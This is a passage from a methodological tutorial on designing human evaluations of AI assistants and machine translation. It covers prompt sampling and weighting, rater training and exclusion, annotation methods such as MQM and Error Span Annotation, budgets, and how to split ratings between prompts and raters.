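The best source of prompts is the operator's own traffic, because the penalties then estimate the losses the system causes in use. Invented test questions tend to be clearer and more complete than those from real customers, who forget the booking number, ask two things at once or paste in an email from the hotel.

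Wu and colleagues drew the NOHARM cases from a database of 4,356 consultations at Stanford, choosing ten of the most consulted specialties. Three physicians read cases at random and picked 149 with enough detail and clinical importance. To protect patients, they altered facts such as exact ages and laboratory values. A case entered the benchmark only if every specialist who reviewed it approved the case and its recommendations. The researchers kept ten cases per specialty.

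Each of these steps has a drawback. Using ten cases per specialty gives a quiet specialty as much influence on the score as a busy one. The reviewers also added missing details to some cases, which the researchers acknowledge may have improved performance. An operator should keep its vague prompts, because only they test whether the assistant asks for a missing booking number.

The company takes a random sample of 2,000 recent conversations, removes names and booking numbers, and groups the requests by task and by how much harm a wrong answer could do. It then draws prompts from each group in proportion to its size, a method called stratified sampling. Refund requests make up 10 per cent of its traffic. A simple random draw of 200 prompts could easily contain from 12 to 28 of them, while a stratified draw contains exactly 20.

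When a request comes from the middle of a conversation, the stored conversation may include version A's earlier replies, and B then has to continue from A's words. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, tested how five models reply to people seeking mental-health support. In longer conversations they kept the clients' original messages but gave each model its own earlier responses as context. This is fairer, although a client's next message may not fit what the model has just said. The company mostly uses opening messages, which have no earlier replies.

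### Oversampling rare, costly cases

Suppose both of B's critical errors occurred among the 20 refund requests. If a version wrongly promises a refund in one refund request out of ten, there is a 12 per cent chance that a sample of 20 will contain no such error. With 100 refund requests, the chance is close to zero. The company could therefore oversample refund requests, for instance by taking 100 of them and 100 other requests.

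It must then undo the distortion when it calculates the score. Each group counts according to its share of real traffic, not its share of the prompts:

average penalty = sum over groups of (share of traffic × average penalty in that group).

The company's invented error counts, split between the two groups, give these averages:

| Group | Share of traffic | A's average penalty | B's average penalty |
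|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | 10% | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| All other requests | 90% | 0.556 | 0.278 |

If the company took 100 prompts from each group, saw the same averages and added up the penalties, A would score 106 and B 278, so A would seem far better. Weighted by traffic share, A averages 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.556 = 0.55 and B averages 0.1 × 2.50 + 0.9 × 0.278 = 0.50. Over 200 conversations, the penalties total 110 and 100, as before.

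Oversampling makes sense here because refund requests are a tenth of the traffic but produce half of B's penalty. The company learns less about ordinary requests, though, because it now has 100 of them instead of 180. It should store each prompt's group in the table so that, if refund requests double, it can recalculate the scores from the old ratings using the new shares.

The extra prompts that test for disclosure of another customer's data have no share of traffic because no customer sent them, so the company reports those results separately and leaves them out of the average.

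### Harder texts in translation research

Good systems handle most real prompts well, so raters can spend many hours confirming that ordinary answers are fine. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers of WMT, an annual conference with a competition for translation systems, chose harder texts because the systems had improved. They used a model that predicts, from the original text alone, how well systems will translate it. They averaged its predictions over each document's paragraphs, kept the hardest documents and removed garbled ones by hand. In the speech category, the sampling discarded 90 per cent of the material, and the manual check then discarded about two thirds of the rest.

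The organisers filtered only the news, speech and social media texts, because they had too little material in the other categories. The unfiltered literary texts were the easiest. In English-to-Estonian, for example, the best system scored 96.8 out of 100 on literary texts and 71.0 on speech. Filtering probably explains only part of that gap, since the speech texts also contained errors from automatic transcription.

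Kocmi and colleagues cut the material further before paying raters, keeping the half on which the systems' translations differed most, because near-identical translations add little to a ranking.

Both filters suit a competition that has to rank many strong systems. They suit an operator less well, because a penalty measured on deliberately hard prompts can't be converted into an average penalty per conversation. The operator can instead treat hard prompts as one more group, measure their share of traffic and reweight them. When A and B give identical answers, raters need to judge the answer only once, since the difference between the versions is zero.

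An operator should also avoid choosing hard prompts from one system's failures. The complaints that the travel company used to build its list of errors would make an unfair prompt set, because version A handled all of those conversations badly. Version B could score better on them simply because it fails on different requests.

### Rewordings, leaks and versions

A system may give the right answer to one wording of a request and the wrong answer to another. For each NOHARM case, Wu and colleagues had language models suggest 20 changes, such as an extra item of medical history. Specialists selected ten that should make no difference to the advice, which produced 1,000 variants of the 100 cases. Every model scored lower on the variants, but scores fell less for the clinical tools than for the general models.

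The travel company can do the same with prompt 41 by adding that the trip was for a birthday or that the customer has booked with the company for ten years. Neither fact changes the refund rule. Ten variants of prompt 41 still test one rule, so the company shouldn't count them as ten independent prompts.

A system can also score well because it has been exposed to the prompts before. Wu and colleagues published some of their cases and kept the others private. Models' scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.95. To test whether comparing the sets would reveal a leak, they put the published cases into one model's context and further trained another model on them. Both models then scored almost perfectly on the published set but not on the private one, a gap that no other model showed.

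This check detects a model that has memorised the published cases but would not detect a leak of the private ones, so the researchers asked the providers of the clinical tools not to retain the data sent to them. The researchers also marked the models they had tested after publishing the sample cases.

In a company, the prompts are more likely to leak through its own developers, who may adjust version B's instructions until it does well on the prompts they know. The travel company therefore draws 100 additional prompts for development and never shows the developers the 200 in the benchmark. If B does much better on the development prompts than on the benchmark prompts, the developers have probably tuned it to the development prompts.

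Once the company has chosen its 200 prompts, it freezes them and gives the set a version number. The stored file contains each prompt's exact text, its group, the facts that a good response must include and the date of the rules that apply. If the refund rules change next year, the correct answer to prompt 41 may change too. The company then issues a new version and compares scores only between systems that answered the same version. WMT collects recent texts every year, so systems are less likely to have trained on them, but scores from different years are based on different texts.

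### Collecting the responses

For each system, the operator should record the exact model version, the sampling settings, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), the documents it can search and the date. Badawi and colleagues publish most of these details for their five models, but one model name ends in "latest". Providers commonly use such names for whichever version they currently serve, so a dated version is safer where one exists.

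The test should use the same settings as the product. Kocmi and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much a model's wording varies, to zero to make their results repeatable. If the travel company's assistant runs at a higher temperature, a test at zero could miss a false promise that the assistant makes one time in five. Badawi and colleagues cut every response to 300 words so that no model would benefit from length. An operator shouldn't do this, since a customer reads the whole reply and a false promise may be in its last sentence.

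Giving every system the same prompt isn't necessarily fair. When Wu and colleagues added instructions that encouraged complete advice, the general models improved and the specialised clinical tools got worse. They also typed cases into some of the products by hand, and every system tested both ways scored lower by hand than through the programming interface. The two kinds of test were run on different dates, which may explain some of the gap. It is safest to test each version with its own system prompt and through the same route that customers use.

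Collecting responses costs little compared with rating them. Kocmi and colleagues put the cost of translating their main test set for all 30 language pairs at $250.80 with the most expensive model and $0.70 with the cheapest. The travel company can therefore store five responses per prompt. It picks one of the five at random for raters to judge.

Rating a second response to the same prompt usually adds less information than rating a response to a new prompt, because with a new prompt the question changes as well as the model's random sampling. The exceptions are prompts on which a rare answer would be very expensive. For the refund requests, a member of staff searches the four spare responses for promises to see whether B invents refunds regularly or only occasionally.

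Raters shouldn't know which system wrote each output. Freitag and colleagues removed the names of the translation systems and showed each rater the documents and systems in a different random order. The company does the same, but a stock greeting may still reveal which responses came from version A. The company leaves the greeting in because removing it would change what customers see. After the rating, it asks raters to guess which version wrote each of a few responses. If they do much better than chance, their opinions of the versions may have influenced their ratings.

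### Professional translators and crowd workers

The choice of raters can change the ranking. The best-known evidence comes from the 2021 study in which Freitag and colleagues rerated translations from the previous year's competition. Crowd workers and professional translators both scored them from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals marked errors under MQM. These are the ranks of six of the ten Chinese-to-English translations, two of them by people:

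| Translation | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| WeChat AI | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| THUNLP | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepMind | 3 | 8 | 8 |

The machine translation system that the crowd ranked first came seventh in the professionals' ranking. Only 0.28 points separated first place from last in the crowd's ranking, so its places were largely near-ties. In English-to-German, the crowd's average scores spanned 0.46 points and the professionals' spanned 1.84, so the crowd barely distinguished between translations that the professionals found very different.

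Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easy to check. In the English-to-German comparison, one of the human translations deliberately paraphrased the source to avoid the obvious wording. The crowd workers ranked it below two of the machine translation systems, while the professionals ranked it above all of the systems.

Some of the difference between the crowd and the professionals is noise, because the crowd gave only one rating per passage and the professionals gave three. The researchers also assume that MQM ratings by professionals are the right standard. Still, two separate groups of professionals, using different methods, produced almost the same ranking. The systems date from 2020, and untrained raters are more likely to miss the subtler errors in better translations.

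By 2025, according to Kocmi and colleagues, WMT's raters included professional translators, linguists, students, employees of an AI company, and a paid crowd of bilingual speakers who had performed well on earlier work. Raters' job titles did not predict how well they agreed. On texts that all raters for a language pair scored, the correlation between raters from the paid crowd was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic and 0.17 for Maasai. The correlation between experienced professionals was 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese.

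Even good raters can give unreliable scores when the instructions leave something out. In the English-to-Serbian task, systems had to write in the Cyrillic alphabet, but Serbian also uses the Latin alphabet, and some systems used that instead. Raters marked every word of those translations as an error, then gave them scores from 10 to 90. A translation researcher who checked the ratings concluded that two of the systems might have deserved better. A sentence in the instructions on how to treat the wrong alphabet would have prevented much of this.

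The travel company chooses three support agents who handle refunds as its raters, because they know the refund rules and have seen what happens when a reply misstates them. A general crowd could judge whether a reply sounds friendly, but not whether the company owes the refund.

It should keep the same agents for as long as possible. In the experiments for *Error Span Annotation*, four groups of raters marked the same English-to-German translations. The two groups using the new method found 0.45 and 1.00 errors per passage, and the two using MQM found 0.53 and 3.37. Since groups with the same instructions differed this much, the researchers mainly blame the choice of raters. Penalties from different groups therefore can't be compared. The dollar figures depend on the raters too, because a group that overlooks half the errors will make both versions look half as expensive.

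### Training and testing the raters

Badawi and colleagues had different people write the rating scheme and apply it. Three clinical experts defined 20 attributes of a response, such as how directly it tells the user what to do. Seven graduate students in psychology and related programmes then rated a shared calibration set independently, discussed their disagreements in a workshop and rated independently again. The researchers compared both rounds with the experts' answers. The students they retained matched the experts 78.8 per cent of the time, with neighbouring grades counting as a match on six of the attributes.

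The travel company can do this on a smaller scale. The manager responsible for refund rules writes the definitions and rates 30 responses. The three agents rate the same responses alone, then discuss every critical or major error they disagree on. Each disagreement that the definitions can't settle becomes a new borderline example with a ruling. The agents then rate 30 new responses, because they might remember the discussion of the old ones. An agent who still disagrees with the manager about which errors are critical isn't ready to start rating.

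After training, the company needs to know whether its raters are still attentive. *Error Span Annotation* replaced part of some translations with random words and showed raters both the original and the damaged copy. Raters using the paper's new method scored the damaged copy lower 86 per cent of the time, but marked the random words as an error only 56 per cent of the time. MQM raters scored it lower 78 per cent of the time and marked the error 76 per cent of the time. Since paid, experienced raters overlook nonsense this often, a single miss is weak evidence that a rater is inattentive.

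WMT has dropped planted errors because of their cost and low reliability. Kocmi and colleagues instead had every rater in a language pair complete one identical task, which shows who is strict and who is erratic. Planted errors are still worthwhile for a company if one kind of error would be very expensive, provided it plants enough of them. The travel company inserts a false refund promise into ten otherwise good replies, leaves those replies out of the score and excludes any rater who catches fewer than five. This rule has a 2 per cent chance of excluding a rater who normally catches 75 per cent of such errors and an 85 per cent chance of excluding one who normally catches 30 per cent.

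### Hidden repeats and exclusion rules

To measure self-agreement, the operator shows a rater some of the same responses again without saying so. For *Error Span Annotation*, raters repeated their work after two months. Their first and second scores correlated at 0.40 under the paper's new method and 0.19 under MQM. Across the two rounds, the MQM raters marked an overlapping stretch of text in only 29 per cent of cases.

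Raters recognise repeated responses more easily after a short gap, but a long gap gives their standards time to change. The travel company has each rater repeat 40 responses after about a week. It oversamples responses with marked errors, because it learns little when a rater twice finds nothing wrong with a good response.

The company writes down its exclusion rules before anyone sees a score. Song and colleagues lost 157 of 377 passages when they dropped one translator, and an exclusion that large could change which version wins. If the company decided whom to exclude after seeing the scores, someone who preferred version B could find a reason to remove the rater who liked it least.

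Strictness alone is not a reason to exclude a rater. In the Chinese-to-English ratings by Freitag and colleagues, the most lenient rater's average penalty was 0.71 times the mean, and the strictest rater's was 1.26 times the mean. Each rater judged all ten systems on the same documents, so a rater's strictness affected every system alike. The company also should not drop rater 3 over the one misgraded promise on prompt 41, because it can correct that grade.

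When the company excludes a rater, it removes all of that person's ratings for both versions and pays a replacement to redo them. It publishes the scores with and without the excluded ratings so that readers can see whether the exclusion rule affected the result.

### Full MQM and Error Span Annotation

In Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters highlight errors and mark each one as minor or major, without assigning MQM's error categories. They then score the whole passage from 0 to 100, with the errors they have just marked in view.

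ESA's designers compared it with MQM on translations by 12 systems and one person. The typical rater needed 34 seconds per passage with ESA and 49 with MQM, which they report as a 32 per cent reduction. Across all the ratings pooled together, the median was 29 seconds with ESA and 38 with MQM, a 23 per cent reduction. They also paid the MQM experts twice the hourly wage, so at the typical rater's speed an MQM rating costs nearly three times as much as an ESA rating.

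ESA, the cheaper method, ranked the systems equally well. Both methods put 94.9 per cent of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as an independent set of MQM ratings did. ESA did worse when the researchers ignored the 0–100 scores and calculated penalties from the marked errors alone. They attribute this partly to the raters' lack of MQM training.

This matters to the travel company, which calculates its penalties from marked errors. Its weights depend only on severity, so its raters don't have to choose categories. They mark errors as minor, major or critical, and the manager sorts the serious ones into types later. The raters also give each response a score from 0 to 100 as a check. If A has better scores but B has lower penalties, the company rereads the responses where the two measures disagree.

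### Several responses on one screen

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) changed the instructions and the layout. A rater sees the original text with several translations in columns beside it, marks the errors in each and gives each a separate score. Scores go up in steps of 5, and the instructions describe how much work a translation in each range still needs. For example, a translation that scores between 65 and 80 needs light proofreading, while one between 45 and 60 is usable only after substantial revision. The instructions stay at the top of the screen, and raters can return to earlier screens to correct their marks.

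The researchers first tested the new, clearer instructions with one translation per screen, before showing raters two together. The instructions alone reduced the average gap between two raters' scores for the same passage from 15.9 points with ordinary ESA to 13.4. Raters also marked more errors and took longer, 167 seconds per passage instead of 151.

The main experiment used English-to-Japanese translations by nine systems and one person. The texts were news, social media posts and short videos, and professional translators rated them with one to four translations per screen. Hidden duplicates measured self-agreement. Disagreement in this table is the average gap between two scores on the 0–100 scale:

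| Translations per screen | Seconds per passage | Disagreement between raters | Disagreement with oneself | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

With three translations per screen, rating time fell by 31 per cent and disagreement between raters fell by 3 points. Raters did not agree more with themselves. The gap between their repeated scores rose from 9.7 to 10.5, which is within the margin of error. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations per screen. Six raters were asked for the most they could manage, and their answers ranged from two to four.

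Raters also marked about a fifth fewer errors with three translations than with one, so some of the time saved may come from less thorough reading. The gap between the best and worst translation narrowed from 22.4 points to 18.7, and when scores are closer together, two raters will differ by fewer points even if they are no more consistent. The ranking was about as stable as before, which suggests that the method remains useful for comparing systems. But an operator that adds up marked errors shouldn't compare penalties from a one-column screen with those from a three-column screen.

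The saving also varied with the material. With three columns, the time per passage fell from 81 to 43 seconds for news and from 100 to 71 seconds for videos, but did not fall for social media posts. Two and four columns did save time on the posts, so the three-column result may be due to chance.

Zouhar and colleagues tested whether a translation's score depended on its position on the screen or on the other translations shown with it. Position made very little difference. A translation lost about 0.2 points when the others on the screen resembled it more, and about 0.5 when one of them was better. The effect of better neighbours reached 1.4 points in one comparison. These effects are small on a 100-point scale, but some systems' averages were only 0.1 points apart. Grouping translations at random spreads the effect across systems but doesn't remove it entirely, because the best system can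 never have a better neighbour.

WMT has since adopted the approach. For its 2026 competition, it planned contrastive ratings and a sampling method that would let people rate almost every system, instead of only those that automatic metrics had preselected (WMT, 2026). For a related task on automatic scoring, it specified three outputs per screen (WMT, 2026). The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the findings under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Several of the method's designers also organise the competition, so its adoption by WMT is not independent confirmation. The experiment behind the numbers above covered one language pair.

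The travel company shows A and B side by side, with the columns in random order. Raters save more time by looking up the refund rule once for both replies than by reading the customer's short message once. A and B always appear together, so random grouping can't even out the effect of being shown beside a better reply, but that effect would tend to widen the gap between them rather than reverse it. The screen shows the relevant rule and a checklist of required facts, so that raters also mark what a reply leaves out.

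### A budget in hours and money

Published rating times are a realistic starting point for estimating how long the rating will take. For English-to-Japanese, Kocmi and colleagues collected 7,182 ratings at an average of 89.2 seconds each, or 178 hours of work. Each system took about 9.4 hours, with about 190 passages rated twice each. The 14 language pairs that used ESA took about 2,100 hours in total. Average times ranged from 23 seconds per passage for English-to-Ukrainian to 101 for English-to-Italian. Because times vary this much, an operator should time a pilot of 20 or 30 responses before settling on an estimate.

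The travel company allows 90 seconds per rating and assumes no saving from the two columns. The other hours and the rate of $40 an hour, including overheads, are invented:

| Work | Calculation | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the required facts | 200 prompts × 3 minutes | 10 | $400 |
| Training and test rounds | 3 raters × 4 hours | 12 | $480 |
| Ratings | 1,200 × 90 seconds | 30 | $1,200 |
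| Hidden repeats | 120 × 90 seconds | 3 | $120 |
| Planted errors, rulings and corrections | Manager's time | 5 | $200 |
| Total | | 60 | $2,400 |

Half of the money pays for the ratings that enter the score. Cutting the rest would save $1,200, but the company would have no evidence that its raters knew the rules or applied them consistently.

Each rater has 11 hours of rating. WMT divides such work into tasks of about an hour to keep it manageable. The company spreads the 11 hours over two weeks, which also leaves time between a rater's first look at a response and its hidden repeat. If a third version arrives while the prompts, rules and raters are still the same, rating it adds 600 ratings and 60 repeats, which cost $660.

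## Deciding how many prompts, raters and ratings to use

The travel company's 1,200 ratings cover 200 prompts, with three ratings per response. The same number could cover 600 prompts with one rating per response, or 60 prompts with ten. The best split depends on how much of the variation in the ratings comes from prompts, raters and noise.

### The variance of an average penalty

Support replies average only about half a penalty point, so a second invented product makes a clearer example. The company also runs a trip planner, whose itineraries fill several pages and average about ten points. The penalty that one rater gives one itinerary is a sum of four parts:

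penalty = overall average + prompt effect + rater effect + residual.

The company wants to know the overall average, which is the mean over every prompt that customers might send and every rater the company might employ. The prompt effect is how much better or worse the planner does on this prompt than usual. It includes luck in the response, because the company stores only one response per prompt. The rater effect is the rater's strictness. The residual is everything else, such as an error the rater missed or one rater's dislike of this itinerary.

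In a crossed design with N prompts and K raters, the average of all the ratings contains N prompt effects, K rater effects and N × K residuals. Averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n, so

variance of the mean penalty = prompt variance / N + rater variance / K + residual variance / (N × K).

The square root of this variance is the standard error, a measure of how far the average typically lands from the true value.

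Suppose the three variances are 16, 1 and 24, and the company can afford 300 ratings of one version of the planner. It could spend them in four ways:

| Design | Prompt term | Rater term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, all rated by the same 3 raters | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 30 prompts, all rated by the same 10 raters | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 300 prompts, all rated by 1 rater | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.06 |
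| 300 prompts, one rating each, shared equally among 10 raters | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

A single rater can cover 300 prompts, but then no other raters average out that person's strictness. Ten raters who all read the same 30 itineraries average out their strictness but see too few prompts. If the ten raters each take 30 different prompts, the company gets 300 prompts and ten raters for the same money. Three raters could not match the standard error of this last design, however many prompts they rated, because their strictness alone adds 0.33 to the variance.

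Advice about "raters per item" therefore mixes up two choices: how many different people take part, and how many of them rate each response. With R raters who share the work equally and k ratings per response, the formula becomes

variance of the mean penalty = prompt variance / N + rater variance / R + residual variance / (N × k).

If the total number of ratings, N × k, is fixed, the residual term is fixed too, so increasing k only reduces the number of prompts.

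Radiologists usually have every reader examine every case, and *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* explains that this is the most efficient design for a given number of readers and cases. This is because each extra reading of the same case adds information. But an operator with thousands of logged prompts has plenty of cases and is limited by rating time.

The number of raters an operator needs depends on how much the raters differ. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* cites advice to use at least four readers, and preferably more, if the results are to apply to other readers. When ratings depend on taste, the number can be far higher. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), listeners compared speech systems for Indian languages, and the ranking became stable only with 100 to 200 raters. Even then, small score differences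 between neighbouring systems remained uncertain.

For a given number of raters, the score is less precise when they do unequal shares of the work. The rater term in the score's variance is the rater variance multiplied by the sum of the squared shares. If one of ten raters does 55 per cent of the work and the others do 5 per cent each, that sum is 0.325, so the term is about as large as it would be with three raters sharing the work equally.

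### What cancels when two versions share prompts and raters

The company mainly wants to know whether a new version of the planner is better than the current one. If both versions answer the same prompts and the same people rate both answers to each prompt, prompt difficulty and rater strictness cancel when the company subtracts one version's average from the other's. So does a rater's dislike of any itinerary for a particular request.

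Three things remain. One version may be unusually good or bad at a particular prompt. A rater may be harder on one version than on the other, for example because its itineraries are longer. And each single rating still contains noise. Suppose the planner's variances split like this:

| Source | Total variance | Same for both versions | Specific to one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 16 | 10 | 6 |
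| Raters | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Residual | 24 | 4 | 20 |

Only the last column affects the comparison. Both versions contribute to it, so

variance of the difference = 2 × (6/N + 0.25/R + 20/(N × k)).

With 300 ratings per version, the standard errors of the difference are:

| Design for each version | Different prompts and raters | Same prompts and raters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 3 raters | 1.07 | 0.65 |
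| 30 prompts, 10 raters | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| 300 prompts, 1 rater | 1.51 | 0.82 |
| 300 prompts, one rating each, 10 raters | 0.68 | 0.47 |

Sharing helps every design, and it helps the single rater most.

Raters' feelings about particular systems can outweigh everything else. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) asked three Bangla speakers to score eight language models' emoji summaries of 290 sentences from 1 to 5. The raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. These differences cancel when the models are compared, since each rater scored all eight. But one rater strongly preferred summaries with more emojis, another preferred them slightly, and the other did not. Leaving out one rater changed the top model in two of the three cases.

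Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that with three raters, no number of sentences would give the models' average scores a reliability of 0.8. With 290 sentences, reaching 0.8 would take 27 raters. Even 27 looks too few, because the models' averages differed by less than the raters' disagreements about the models would produce by chance. The usual estimate of the real variation between models would therefore be zero, and if the models don't differ, no number of raters can rank them reliably.

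Whether rater strictness matters depends on how the company uses the score. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial that uses simulated ratings, separates relative error, which affects how scores compare, from absolute error, which also includes anything that raises or lowers all the scores. The company needs a small relative error to choose between versions, and strictness cancels out of that comparison. Estimating the dollar cost of the planner's mistakes requires a small absolute error, which strictness can increase.

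The company could drop the rater term if it claimed only to report how these particular people judge the planner. Kishore allows this for a fixed panel of AI raters, provided the report states the narrower claim. Dropping the term is harder to defend with employees, because some will have left by the next round.

### Single ratings in translation research

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence for rating each response only once. The researchers, at Google, collected MQM ratings of translations from a 2022 competition, with 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese versions of the same 181 documents. One version in each language was by a person. Three professional translators, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, rated every version of each document. They produced nearly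 140,000 segment ratings, and most segments were one sentence long.

Because every output had three ratings, the researchers could simulate smaller studies. For each study design, they repeatedly drew a subset of the ratings, ranked the systems by average penalty, and checked whether the rankings agreed.

The stable ranking probability is the share of cases in which one study confirms the order of systems found by another study of the same design. The second study must put every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first study in the same order, though its own differences need not be significant. A difference is significant if chance would rarely produce one so large. Each pair of studies is counted twice, with each study taking a turn as the first.

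For example, suppose a company runs the same benchmark three times on versions A, B and C:

| Run | Order, best first | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A better than C |
| 2 | B, A, C | A and B both better than C |
| 3 | A, C, B | A better than B |

There are six comparisons because the findings of each of the three runs can be checked against the other two. Run 2 found B better than C, but run 3 ranked C above B. Run 3 found A better than B, but run 2 contradicts this. The findings hold in the other four comparisons, so the stable ranking probability is 4/6, or 0.67.

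The measure gives no credit for getting most of the pairs right. Riley and colleagues tried about a dozen alternatives, including average Kendall's tau, and all supported the same advice. But many of the systems were so far apart that almost any study ordered them correctly, so the other measures could not vary much.

This measure can mislead an operator comparing two similar versions, because a study that finds no significant differences counts as perfectly stable. Ten ratings by an inattentive rater could therefore score close to 1. This was less of a problem for Riley and colleagues, whose simulated studies nearly always found some significant differences.

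Riley and colleagues most firmly advise having the same rater rate every system's output for a given document. For German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with unrestricted assignment. They also tried giving each rater one output from every system, but from different documents. This cancels out a rater's general strictness but not a document's difficulty or a rater's reaction to its subject, and it generally helped less. The travel company already has the same rater judge both systems' outputs by showing A and B side by side, although Riley's raters saw one translation at a time.

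The researchers also recommend giving raters equal workloads, but the evidence conflicts. Rankings were more stable with equal workloads for German, but with very unequal workloads for Chinese. The researchers point out that the Chinese raters agreed more about the overall ranking but less about individual documents, so a study in which one person rated most of the material tended to reach the same ranking whoever that person was.

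The small number of raters may also have contributed. The Chinese documents formed two groups, each with its own three raters. If one person rates a whole group, there are only nine possible combinations of raters, so one in nine pairs of simulated studies would use exactly the same people and agree automatically. This was much rarer for the German documents, which formed seven groups. Giving raters equal shares of the work is still the better default, because the sum of squared shares is lowest when everyone does the same amount.

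Riley and colleagues only weakly support normalisation, which puts each rater's scores on a common average and spread to adjust for differences between raters. It helped most in studies that ignored their other advice.

For a fixed number of ratings, rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The variance formula predicts this, provided the number of raters stays the same. The researchers drew new documents for each simulated study because two double-rated studies would otherwise have shared more of the same stored ratings and agreed more for that reason alone.

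The study had only three ratings per document to draw from, so it could not fairly test using more than two. Its raters were experienced professionals, and the researchers warn that the advice may suit untrained raters less well. The advice also concerns ranking systems, not measuring the absolute quality of one. The advice to rate more prompts once each applies well to choosing between versions when an operator scores them by average penalty, as the study did. It applies less well when the result depends on a few critical errors, because Riley's raters graded errors only as minor or major.

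### The case for ten or more ratings per item

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) recommend almost the opposite in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They studied how many human ratings it takes to show that one model is better than another when people disagree about the right answer. No public dataset had enough ratings per item to test large designs, so they used a simulator.

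The simulator starts from a real dataset, such as social media comments that people have rated for toxicity. It estimates how the average rating and the amount of disagreement vary from comment to comment. It then generates simulated comments with the same pattern and draws any number of ratings for them. Model A's answers come from the same distribution as the people's ratings. Model B's answers have the same spread, but the simulator shifts their average on each comment by a random amount. Because A is better by design, the researchers can count how many ratings a significance test needs to detect the difference.

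They fitted the simulator to seven datasets, most of them about offensive or abusive language and one consisting of Amazon product reviews. They compared the models in three main ways:

- Mean absolute error is the gap between a model's average answer and the people's average rating, averaged over all items.
- Wins is the share of items on which A comes closer to the people than B does.
- Earth mover's distance measures how far one would have to move a model's answers along the scale to reproduce the people's ratings.

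With the middle of three shift sizes, the smallest sufficient budget for mean absolute error ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 ratings across the seven datasets. In six of them, that budget used 100 ratings per item, the most the comparison allowed. The researchers report that a benchmark with 1,000 items needs at least 25 raters per item. For wins, they recommend more items rather than more ratings per item, although 100 ratings per item also gave the smallest sufficient budget in six datasets.

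Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the method to categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". Their simulator gives each item its own category probabilities and draws labels from them. They fitted it to several datasets, including 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, and tried budgets of up to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 per item. Again, one model matched the human raters and the other was a degraded copy.

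Two of their four metrics illustrate the results. Accuracy takes the most common human label as correct and counts how often the model's most common answer matches it. Total variation compares the full proportions: if 60 per cent of people call a comment toxic and 90 per cent of the model's answers do, the distance is 0.3. These were the smallest budgets that detected the better model at one setting of the gap between the two:

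| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness across 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

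In their summary of this work, Korn and Welty conclude that one, three or five raters per item are often too few and more than ten are often needed, but that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

The budgets for total variation look less attractive because they cover so few items. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover eight comments, and 250 at 240 per item cover one. So few items are enough in the simulator because the degraded model can go wrong on any item. A random sample of eight of the travel company's 200 support prompts would miss both of B's false refund promises about 92% of the time.

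The researchers have not checked their results by collecting new data, which they say would have cost too much. Both simulators treat every rating as coming from a different anonymous person, so neither models a rater who is strict across many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues found that tracking individual raters increased the number of ratings needed.

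### Why the advice differs

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the best way to allocate ratings depends on their purpose. Riley and colleagues rank systems by average penalty, while Homan's and Pandita's groups mainly test how closely a model reproduces the spread of human opinion on each item.

A hypothetical comment shows why that second purpose needs many ratings. People's toxicity ratings for the comment follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Model A's answers follow the same curve, while model B's have the same spread but a mean of 2.5. With one human rating and one answer from each model, the expected absolute error is 1.13 for A and 1.20 for B. Almost all of each error is noise, and the gap is only 0.07. When 100 ratings and 100 answers from each model are averaged, the expected errors fall to 0.11 and 0.50, and the gap grows to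 0.39. Adding more items instead would not widen the expected gap.

With an average penalty, by contrast, if the new planner's itineraries are really half a point worse, the expected difference is half a point whether each response gets one rating or 100. Extra ratings only reduce the noise, and new prompts reduce it further because they also average out variation between prompts.

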